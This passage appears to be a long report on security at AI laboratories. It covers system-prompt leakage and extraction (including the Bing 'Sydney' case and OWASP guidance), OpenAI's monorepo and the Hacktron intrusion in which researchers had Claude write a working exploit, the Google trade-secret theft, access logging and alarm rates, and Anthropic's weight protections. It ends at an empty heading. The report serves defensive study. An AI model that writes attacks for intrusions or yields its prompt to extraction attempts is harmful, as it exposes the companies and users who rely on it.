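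| What tends to go wrong | A bad prompt stays in use while the team prepares a release | One person or one stolen token changes every conversation at once |

A registry suits a chatbot that needs quick corrections, but it also makes review easy to skip. The laboratory can keep the prompt in its repository and have an automated job copy each approved version to the registry. Only that job's service account may add versions, and the staff on duty may only switch back to an earlier approved one.

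The job's token then becomes as valuable to an attacker as Amazon's build token was. If the assistant checks each prompt against the approval log, and the job can't write to that log, a stolen token isn't enough to put a new prompt into use.

### Whether to keep prompts secret

A company that stops customers from editing a system prompt still can't reliably stop them from reading it. The model receives the prompt as text alongside the user's message, so a user can try to make the model repeat, translate or summarise it. Microsoft told its Bing chatbot to keep the internal name "Sydney" secret, and users extracted that instruction, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The public collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. Prompts can also leak without anyone questioning the model. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts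 for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the instructions for characters such as a therapist and a conspiracy theorist.

Companies often respond by telling the model more firmly not to reveal its prompt. The blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that this makes the model suspicious of ordinary users and doesn't stop a determined user from extracting the prompt. xAI gave such an instruction to one part of Grok Build, its programming assistant, and in July 2026 published the file that contains it.

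OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The prompt therefore shouldn't contain passwords, access tokens or rules about who may do what. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Instead of hiding the number, the bank has to make its payment system refuse transfers over the limit regardless of the model's output, because a model may not apply a rule the same way every time.

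OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules from the model's responses, without seeing the prompt's wording. It recommends splitting tasks that need different levels of access among several AI agents and applying least privilege to each agent.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Developers should assume that users can discover all of this. The severity of a leak ranges from trivial to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the exposed material.

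Companies still have commercial reasons to keep prompts secret. *Module 7*, a training page from the security company F5, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code. A competitor can quickly copy a prompt that may have taken months to refine, and the text may mention unreleased features. Invicti also notes that an attacker who knows the prompt's rules can target prompt injection more precisely.

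These are real losses, but the company can do little to prevent them once customers can question the model. It can still protect drafts and prompts for unreleased products with ordinary file permissions. For a live prompt that contains no credentials, controlling edits matters more than secrecy, because someone who rewrites the prompt can make the assistant mislead every customer, while a competitor who copies it may win some of them.

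Secrecy can also make bad edits harder to catch. Users reported the February instruction because they could see it, and Babuschkin said at the time that xAI left its prompts unprotected for that reason. In July 2025, after Grok 4 had begun searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, and anyone could read the exact change in the public GitHub repository.

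Willison suggests closing the gap between the public and live prompts by updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. The repository would still not show changes to Grok's behaviour made by other means. The Decoder reports that by April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about xAI's other ways of steering the model.

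## Wide internal access to code and research at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could also read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The article, which The Indian Express carried, relies mainly on five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.

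Programmers call a shared repository like this a monorepo. An engineer can change a common function and every program that uses it in one step, which is harder when the programs are in separate repositories. The drawback, as Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, is that a monorepo doesn't isolate projects from each other. On GitHub, read permission covers a whole repository, so a company can't hide one folder from people who need the rest.

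### The warnings and OpenAI's reply

Even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information relatively easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, although employees often modified them.

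OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively", and that it would keep strengthening its defences. OpenAI also made several specific claims:

- Much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.
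- The monorepo does not contain all of its code, or critical details of its models, including the weights.
- It has restricted access to sensitive research. One of Reuters' sources agreed.
- It now reviews its internal tools regularly, and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

Most of this describes the company now, whereas the complaints go back years, so both sides may be right. The phrase "much of" its most sensitive work also leaves some of that work unaccounted for. In the reply Reuters reports, Widmann does not say whether management acted on the early warnings.

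OpenAI has been spending more on security since the summer of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to defence, and that they had found and fixed several serious problems. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that brought together more than 250 people to examine hundreds of systems. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced another such effort. It will work with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, and pay up to four times as much to researchers who report critical flaws, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

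### The outsider who read Slack in 2023

Early in 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. Reuters says these details included information about GPT-4. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI says the intruder saw only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

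Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the police either, because they believed the intruder had no link to a foreign government. This second reason is weak, because someone who steals a training method for private reasons can still sell it to a state. The public found out in July 2024 from a report in the *New York Times* (see also Fortune, 2024).

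Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared his memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members after the intrusion. He later said that OpenAI had fired him after he raised his concerns with the board. OpenAI denies that this was the reason.

### Hacktron's route to the monorepo in 2026

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, went from a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum to its monorepo in less than 72 hours. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives most of the steps:

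1. On 23 July the researchers found a bug in the way that Discourse, the software behind the forum, processed certain image files. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to write an attack, but it didn't work.
2. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. By the next day, the new model had written an attack that worked and the researchers had access to the forum's server.
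3. There they found login tokens belonging to the forum's users. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.
4. One employee's account was set up to use Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, with the company's private code on GitHub. Through it, the researchers could read the monorepo and suggest changes.
5. They proposed a harmless edit to a documentation file, as proof, and stopped. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the edit.

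The third step was the most serious failure, because a token for a discussion forum should not have given access to anything else. OpenAI has since narrowed what those tokens can do and revoked the affected ones. Discourse fixed its bug on 25 July, the day it learned of the problem.

The accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb says they stopped short of reading source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and file metadata in private repositories. Code changes usually contain some code, so the researchers probably saw a little.

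| | Intruder of 2023 | Hacktron, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Slack channels open to all staff, including discussion of how OpenAI's technology worked | Several employees' ChatGPT accounts and the monorepo |
| Did not reach | The systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models | Any model weights, as far as anyone has reported |
| Could have gone further? | Unknown | Probably. The researchers thought connected Slack and email accounts were within reach but did not test this |

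Accounts also differ to some extent on how valuable the monorepo is. People familiar with it told the *Journal* that it holds the methods that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, though probably not the weights. OpenAI says that it doesn't contain critical details of the models, but a thief might value details that OpenAI doesn't consider critical.

Both intruders needed very little privilege. The first intruder read what every employee could read, and Hacktron used an ordinary employee's access to the code. Review by a second person kept Hacktron's edit out of the code, but there was no similar check on reading.

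### The case for leaving everything open

A researcher whose training run keeps failing can search the shared code and find that another team has already fixed the same fault. Colleagues who can see each other's work can also find mistakes in it. An open culture helps with recruitment too, since many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work freely. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture, to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

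Speed also matters commercially. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was criticizing them, but he also described their incentives fairly. Nobody quoted in these reports has measured how much faster open access makes research.

The argument was easier to accept when OpenAI was small. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, said the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees during his year there (Çelebi (2025), in *A former engineer reveals what it’s really like inside OpenAI*). Over that year, the number of people who could read a company-wide Slack channel would have tripled, even if its access settings stayed the same.

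A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over any particular employee's account in a year. The chance of getting at least one of *n* accounts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each employee's account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63% for 1,000 employees and 95% for 3,000. If only 30 people can read a particular project, the chance of it being exposed through one of their accounts is about 3%. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the formula assumes that accounts are compromised independently, which often isn't true. Hacktron's attack exposed several at once. The 3% also leaves out administrators who can open every project. Still, when everyone can read everything, an attacker can reach any project by targeting the most careless employee in the company.

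### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

The obvious remedy is to divide the company's research into compartments, each open only to the people who work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the main principle of their RAND report on protecting research methods. Compartments limit what an attacker can learn from one stolen account, and fewer people know all of the company's best techniques.

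Weights are easier to confine than many valuable methods because they are too large to memorise, while the methods are small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much an idea is worth and how hard it is to steal, and experts at their workshop said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. File permissions don't help once somebody knows an idea, so compartments are used to limit how many people learn it.

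Whether an idea justifies a compartment also depends on how long it stays valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A trick that halves the computing power needed for training might therefore give a lab roughly eight months' lead over its competitors, or less if one of them is about to discover it independently. Many tricks give a much shorter lead and don't justify a compartment.

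### What compartments cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the cost with an invented company. One team has a training recipe that uses much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which data to collect and wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. The rows below start with no precautions and then follow RAND's five security levels:

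| Arrangement | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| Secure logins only | She opens the other team's repository | The recipe, and whatever else any employee can read |
| Need-to-know sharing | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
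| Formal compartments | An approved researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | The same, and asking several teams for material would trigger an alert |
| Separate encryption keys | Two people on the other team approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, even if the attacker controls all her team's servers |
| Separate buildings | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary over on removable media | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

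Need-to-know sharing brings the biggest gain because the attacker no longer gets the recipe, and Dr. Chen only has to message her manager and wait. The measures in the later rows protect against much more capable attackers and dishonest employees, but they change how everybody works.

The example favors compartments by assuming that the summary is right. If the other team has misjudged how the recipe depends on the data, Dr. Chen can't notice the mistake, and her team may spend months collecting the wrong data. This is the strongest argument for open access, and a company with compartments has to address it by letting a few people from outside each team check the work.

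The 20 experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on the basic measures. Few disputed the need for security or the drawbacks of strict measures, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation. A sensible policy for most laboratories would be to share a short list of valuable methods on a need-to-know basis and allow open access to nearly everything else. A company that expects a determined foreign intelligence service to target it needs stricter controls.

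### Why narrow roles multiply

Compartments also create work for whoever manages permissions. By the time the small laboratory from the earlier examples has 300 people in 12 teams, working on 10 projects, its five roles no longer suffice. If access depends on the team, the project, the kind of file (code, data or results) and whether the person may read or write, there are

12 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 720

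possible roles, more than two for every employee. The laboratory won't need them all, but each time an existing role is nearly right for somebody, an administrator has to create another or hand out one that is too broad. Busy administrators often choose the broad one.

Attribute-based access control avoids this by computing each decision from facts about the person and the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add it to roles at the same level as formal compartments. A simple rule might allow person *u* to read file *f* if and only if

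project(*f*) ∈ projects(*u*) and sensitivity(*f*) ≤ clearance(*u*)

Here projects(*u*) is the set of projects the person works on, and clearance(*u*) is the highest sensitivity they may see. One rule then covers every team, and adding a project doesn't require a new role. But the rule depends on accurate labels. If somebody files a secret training recipe under the wrong project, people who shouldn't have access can read it.

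### How people collect permissions

An engineer who moves to another team may need her old permissions for a few weeks to hand over her work, so nobody removes them immediately. Leftover permissions cause no errors, so they are often never removed. If she starts with four roles and changes teams once a year, gaining four roles and losing one each time, she has 13 after three years. Anyone who then takes over her account can read the work of four teams.

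The usual remedy is a periodic access review. Managers receive a list of their staff's permissions, for example every three months, and confirm or remove each one. In a company of 3,000 people with 13 roles each, managers would have to make 39,000 decisions per review, which would take 325 hours at 30 seconds per decision. Many managers will approve the whole list without reading it. Even if they review it carefully, an old permission can stay in place for up to three months between reviews.

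Access reviews work better if more of the process is automated. The system can show when each person last used a permission, remove permissions that nobody confirms, and start a review whenever someone changes teams. The laboratory has to exempt some rarely used permissions from removal, such as the one for restoring files after a disaster, so that they are available when needed.

Project-based groups reduce the number of access decisions. The laboratory attaches all the permissions for a project to one group, with a named owner and an end date. When an engineer leaves the project, the owner removes her from the group and she loses its permissions. If the owner forgets, her access still ends on the group's end date. Owners can undermine this by renewing groups automatically or by adding anybody who might be useful, so somebody else should approve renewals for sensitive work.

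### What internal AI search changes

Until recently, an employee with access to a huge repository could read any file in it but was unlikely to find the important ones. Reuters' sources said that the density of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred some attackers in the past, but that AI agents can now search that much material. Companies also give such tools to their own staff. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 had used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

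An AI search tool can break compartments outright if it reads files under its own service account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools may show people restricted material that they have no permission to open. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the solution is to check the permissions of the person asking before the model sees any text:

files the tool may use = files that match the question ∩ files the person may read

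The check has to happen at every question, because permissions change. It fails if the company has fine-tuned the model on internal documents, because the model may then repeat what it learned to anyone, with no file left to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend controlling which methods go into training data.

Even a search tool that applies permissions perfectly makes broad access riskier. An employee could ask which techniques had saved the most computing power on an unreleased model, and the tool might combine a Slack discussion, a configuration file and a table of test results into a usable recipe. Each source might have seemed harmless to the person who set its permissions. Before introducing such a tool, a company should review what "everyone can read" covers and exclude its restricted repositories from the general search.

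Coding agents need the same limits on access. Plumb notes that they can have broad, persistent access, and Hacktron reached the monorepo through a coding agent. An agent fixing a bug in one program could have read access to only that program's repository for a few hours. If the program is in a monorepo, the agent can also read the rest of the code unless the company first copies the relevant folders elsewhere.

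## The theft of AI files at Google and what access logs record

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. Google's systems recorded the uploads, but Google did not discover them until late December 2023, after he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets.

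The files he took described the chips, networking hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, but did not include model weights.

### Access he was entitled to

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the case. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps processors run AI programs efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres and the models they supported. Google required two-factor login for every work account, but Ding could pass this check because he was logging in to his own account.

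The two sides disagreed about how many other people had the same access. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. This mattered because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury evidently thought Google had done enough, but its verdict doesn't establish who could open each document.

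### A year of copying

Ding pasted material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Google had data loss prevention software, which checks for confidential material leaving a network. But a Google security manager testified that the pasting had removed information identifying the documents as Google's, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Software looking for that information would not have distinguished the PDFs from other files.

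Estimates of how much he took grew as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he took more than 500 files, and the February 2025 version raised that to more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's final count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions 14,000 files, but that is probably the number of pages.

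On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. He said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 26 December he resigned. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

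| What Ding did | What Google recorded | When anyone looked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted documents into Apple Notes, 2022 to 2023 | Prosecutors mention no record of this step | Apparently not at the time |
| Uploaded the PDFs, 2022 to 2023 | File transfers from its network | After 29 December 2023 |
| Uploaded more files from China, 2 December 2023 | The transfer | Within six days |
| Had a colleague scan his badge at the office, 4 to 8 December 2023 | Badge scans and camera footage | On about 29 December |
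| Downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, December 2023 | Probably nothing, since the account and computer were both his | Investigators, afterwards |

Google compared employees' badge scans with the network addresses they logged in from, and a mismatch was supposed to alert its security team. The fake badge scans should therefore have helped Google catch him, because a login from China on a day when his badge was scanned in California would have been a mismatch, unless he had disguised his connection. Prosecutors do not report that the security team received an alert.

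Google's most damaging mistake was probably not searching the engineer's history when it interviewed him. A search on 8 December would most likely have found the older uploads, since the same search found them three weeks later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The download therefore came after the interview, when Google already knew he had sent company files to a personal account.

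### The conviction and the sentence

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

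On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

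In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Either description reflects badly on Google, because the thief used copy and paste and Google did not notice for 19 months.

### What one log record contains

Google could reconstruct the uploads because it had kept records of them. Suppose the small laboratory from the earlier examples stores its base checkpoints in Amazon S3, and a pre-training engineer reads part of checkpoint 41. CloudTrail, the service that records requests to Amazon's cloud, can produce a record with these fields, among others:

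| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2026-10-12T09:14:07Z | When the request happened, in universal time |
| `userIdentity` | Role "pretraining-engineer", session "engineer-07" | Which role and login made the request |
| `eventName` | GetObject | The operation, here reading a file |
| `requestParameters` | Bucket "base", file "checkpoint-41/part-003" | Which file |
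| `sourceIPAddress` | 203.0.113.24 | The network address the request came from |
| `userAgent` | aws-cli/2 | Which program made the request |
| `additionalEventData` | 8,388,608 bytes sent; signature in the header | How much data S3 sent, and whether the requester used a signed link |
| `errorCode` | Absent | S3 allowed the request; a refusal would appear as "AccessDenied" |

Some of these fields are more reliable than others. The program making the request supplies its own name for `userAgent`, so a thief can enter anything. The network address may belong to a relay. Amazon checks the identity, but a thief who has stolen the engineer's session will appear in the log as the engineer.

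If an engineer reads a checkpoint through a training job, the access log records the job's service account instead of the engineer's. An investigator then needs a second log showing who started the job, and has to match the two logs by time. Matching them is much easier if each job has its own identity.

Access logs don't record why an engineer wanted a file or what she did with it afterwards. The entry is the same whether she read a checkpoint to debug it or to sell it.

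### What Amazon and Google record by default

Amazon and Google automatically record changes to settings, such as making a bucket public. But they record reads of files in ordinary storage, such as downloading a checkpoint, only if the customer turns this on.

| | Amazon CloudTrail | Google Cloud Audit Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings | On by default | Always on |
| How long the free record lasts | 90 days | 400 days |
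| Reads of individual files in storage | Off by default | Off by default |
| Uploads, overwrites and deletions of files | Off by default | Off by default |
| List price for recording file operations | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | $0.50 per gibibyte of logs after the first 50 each month |
| How long file records last | Until the customer deletes them | 30 days unless the customer changes it |

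A laboratory that has never changed these settings could therefore find out who made its bucket public, but not who downloaded the weights while it was public. The default logs also would not record who sabotaged a checkpoint by overwriting it, because that is also an operation on a file.

To record file reads on Amazon, an administrator creates a trail, which is an instruction to save records to a bucket, and adds "data events" for S3. The administrator can limit these events to the buckets that hold weights. On Google Cloud, the administrator turns on "Data Access" logs for Cloud Storage and selects both data reads and data writes. This setting applies to all the storage in a project, so a laboratory that wants to log only its weights should keep them in a separate project.

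Google also lets administrators exempt particular accounts from these logs. They may want to exempt a training account that fills the log by reading millions of small files, but an attacker who takes over that account can then read the weights without leaving a record. Google also doesn't produce Data Access records for files in a public bucket, so a laboratory that accidentally makes a bucket public may never learn who downloaded which files.

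### What logging costs

Companies usually leave file logging off because it produces so many records. Download programs fetch large files in pieces, so reading a 1-terabyte checkpoint at 8 mebibytes a piece takes about 120,000 requests. Logging these requests costs about 12 cents on Amazon. On Google Cloud, it costs about 11 cents if each record takes up 2 kilobytes and the free allowance has run out.

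Logging even 5,000 such reads a month would cost only about $600 on Amazon and $530 on Google Cloud, excluding storage of the Amazon logs, which is very little compared with the cost of training the model. Logging can cost much more for datasets of billions of small files, but the laboratory can leave those out and still log every read of its weights. Writing the programs that search the logs probably costs more than the logging.

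### Model registries

A model registry's history can make the weights seem better monitored than they are. On Amazon's SageMaker registry, CloudTrail automatically records when somebody registers a model version or approves it for use. But the registry only points to the weights, which are stored in an S3 bucket. Anyone with permission to read that bucket can download the weights without going through the registry, and by default the download leaves no record.

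The laboratory therefore has to log reads of the bucket behind the registry, and should let only the registry's programs and the inference service read that bucket. On a registry hosted by another party, the customer gets whatever log the host provides. Hugging Face offers paying organisations an audit log, but it mainly covers administrative actions such as changes to members and repository settings. Before putting an unreleased model on any hosted registry, a laboratory should download a test file and check whether the download appears in the log.

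### How long to keep the records

The Ding case gives some idea of how long a laboratory needs to keep its logs. Google searched Ding's history on about 29 December 2023, 587 days after his first upload to the first account and 241 days after his last upload to it.

| If Google had kept its records for | The earliest record on 29 December 2023 would date from | How much of the first year's copying it could have seen |
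|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29 November 2023 | None |
| 90 days | 30 September 2023 | None |
| 400 days | 24 November 2022 | About the last five months |
| 2 years | 29 December 2021 | All of it |

If Google had kept only 90 days of records, it would have known only about the December uploads. Two years is a reasonable minimum for keeping records of weight reads. The laboratory with 5,000 reads a month would eventually pay about $260 a month to keep its records that long, at Google Cloud's list price of 1 cent per gibibyte per month after the first 30 days.

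Longer retention costs more, and it also gives anyone who steals the records more information about which employees to target, because the records show when each person works, from where and on what. The small laboratory already lets only its auditor read the Log, and it should also avoid recording more about people than an investigation would need.

### Keeping the log away from the people in it

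A thief who can edit the log can remove his own entries. In the small laboratory, none of the five roles has permission to write to the Log or delete from it, but the administrator who assigns the roles could give himself that permission, as could an attacker with his login.

The usual solution is to send the records to a separate cloud account with different administrators. No one should have both access to the weights and any permission in the log account. On Amazon's cloud, a company can set up a single trail that covers all its accounts and that the administrators of individual accounts cannot switch off. The equivalent on Google Cloud is to route every project's records to a log store in a separate project.

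The laboratory can also make the records impossible to delete for a fixed period. In the strictest mode of Amazon S3's Object Lock, not even the account owner can delete a locked file early. Google offers a similar lock for log stores. But if an engineer accidentally logs a customer's personal data, the laboratory has to keep it until the period ends, even if the customer asks the laboratory to delete it.

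CloudTrail can also make tampering visible. Once an hour, it lists the hash of every log file it has delivered and signs the list. Each list also includes the hash of the one before:

*D*ₜ = (hashes of the log files from hour *t*, SHA-256(*D*ₜ₋₁))

If a thief edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the list. If he deletes a whole list, the next list still refers to the missing one. He can't forge a replacement because he lacks Amazon's private key. The customer has to switch this feature on, and somebody has to run the check, because an altered log can still be read even if it would fail the check.

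### Why most alarms are false

Nobody can read 5,000 log entries a month with care, so laboratories use software that raises an alarm when a read looks unusual, for example because of the hour, the location or the amount of data. Suppose the small laboratory's software flags 1% of legitimate reads by mistake and catches 90% of thefts. With *n* legitimate reads and *t* thefts in a month, a false-alarm rate *f* and a detection rate *d*, the share of alarms that are real is

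*dt* / (*dt* + *fn*)

If there is one theft, the result depends heavily on how many legitimate reads surround it:

| Legitimate reads in the month | Expected false alarms | Expected true alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.9 | 31% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. With 5,000 reads, a security officer who spends half an hour on each alarm needs about 25 hours to check them all, and about 98% are false, so she will probably start closing them after a glance. With 200 reads, she needs an hour and a half and has good reason to take each alarm seriously.

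To get the same 31% with 5,000 reads, the laboratory would need software that makes 25 times fewer false alarms and still catches 90% of thefts. This is hard because stricter settings tend to reduce false alarms but also catch fewer thefts. It is often easier to let fewer people read the weights. Applying least privilege in this way leaves fewer people able to steal the file and makes each remaining read stand out more.

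The example assumes a theft every month, which favors the software. If one happens every ten years, the laboratory with 5,000 monthly reads gets 6,000 false alarms for each theft, and the one with 200 reads gets 240. A security officer would see about three true alarms in a 35-year career. The calculation also counts each read as one event, but CloudTrail may record it as 120,000 requests. The software has to group these requests before classifying them, or one ordinary download could set off 1,200 false alarms.

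If Ding's lawyers were right that 160,000 people could open many of the documents, no software could have flagged his opening them as unusual. Only the copying and uploads were unusual, and he disguised those.

### Making legitimate reads predictable

The small laboratory can reduce how often people read model weights without stopping anyone's work. Its evaluators already test models through a restricted endpoint instead of downloading them. Engineers who want statistics about a checkpoint could use a fixed program to compute them. Only the occasional engineer who has to inspect the weights directly would still need to read them.

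Most of the remaining reads come from programs, whose behaviour is easier to predict. The inference service should read only the approved version, from known machines, when it starts. The laboratory can write this as a rule and raise an alarm whenever a read breaks it:

alarm if identity ∉ expected identities, or address ∉ expected addresses, or file ≠ approved version

Such a rule causes few false alarms if somebody updates it when the machines change. It won't catch an attacker who controls the inference service on its usual machine and reads the file the service is supposed to read. To catch that attacker, the laboratory has to monitor the data leaving the machine.

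It can also add a decoy, a file that looks like an unreleased checkpoint but that nobody has a reason to open. With *n* close to zero, almost any alarm is worth investigating. A backup program or a curious colleague may still set off the alarm, and a careful insider who knows about the decoy will avoid it.

Even a correct alarm can come too late to stop a theft. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief needs about 13 minutes to copy a 1-terabyte checkpoint. CloudTrail typically delivers its records after about five minutes, which leaves the security officer roughly eight minutes to read the alarm, decide it is real and cut the connection. To stop the copy, a laboratory also needs other controls, such as two-party authorisation or an egress limit.

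### Two later cases at xAI and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. The complaint alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July, days before he resigned, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI says it discovered the copying in August during a routine review of its security software's logs. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but the order does not decide whether he stole anything.

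If its account is right, xAI found the copying within weeks, whereas Google took 19 months. xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. Deleting logs from a laptop helps a thief only if no other copy exists, and xAI's security software had apparently kept one. Compressing and renaming a file hides what it contains, much as pasting did for Ding, but a reviewer can still see that an employee sent a large file to personal storage shortly before resigning.

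The OpenAI case involves a kind of spying that file logs mostly can't record. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national then working as an engineer at OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that prosecutors accuse him of concealing an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. They say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment.

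Prosecutors also say that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An ordinary storage log may not help much in tracing such a search, because it may show only that the tool's service account opened some documents. The tool has to record who asked, what they asked and which documents it used in the answer. A reviewer who saw any one of those questions alone might think it harmless, and a file log would not show anything the recorder picked up.

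## How Anthropic guards its model weights

Anthropic uses two controls that can stop a thief before they finish copying the weights. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a request before the system grants access. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both, but it is the company's own account and gives few technical details.

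Anthropic published the report in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments, requires stronger protection for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Level 3 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also applies the Level 3 security rules to any model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic.

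Anthropic applied the level 3 rules to Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The rules require the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic added more than 100 controls, many of them common in security-conscious companies, such as allowing only approved programs to run on laptops. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just within the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

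### One request for access

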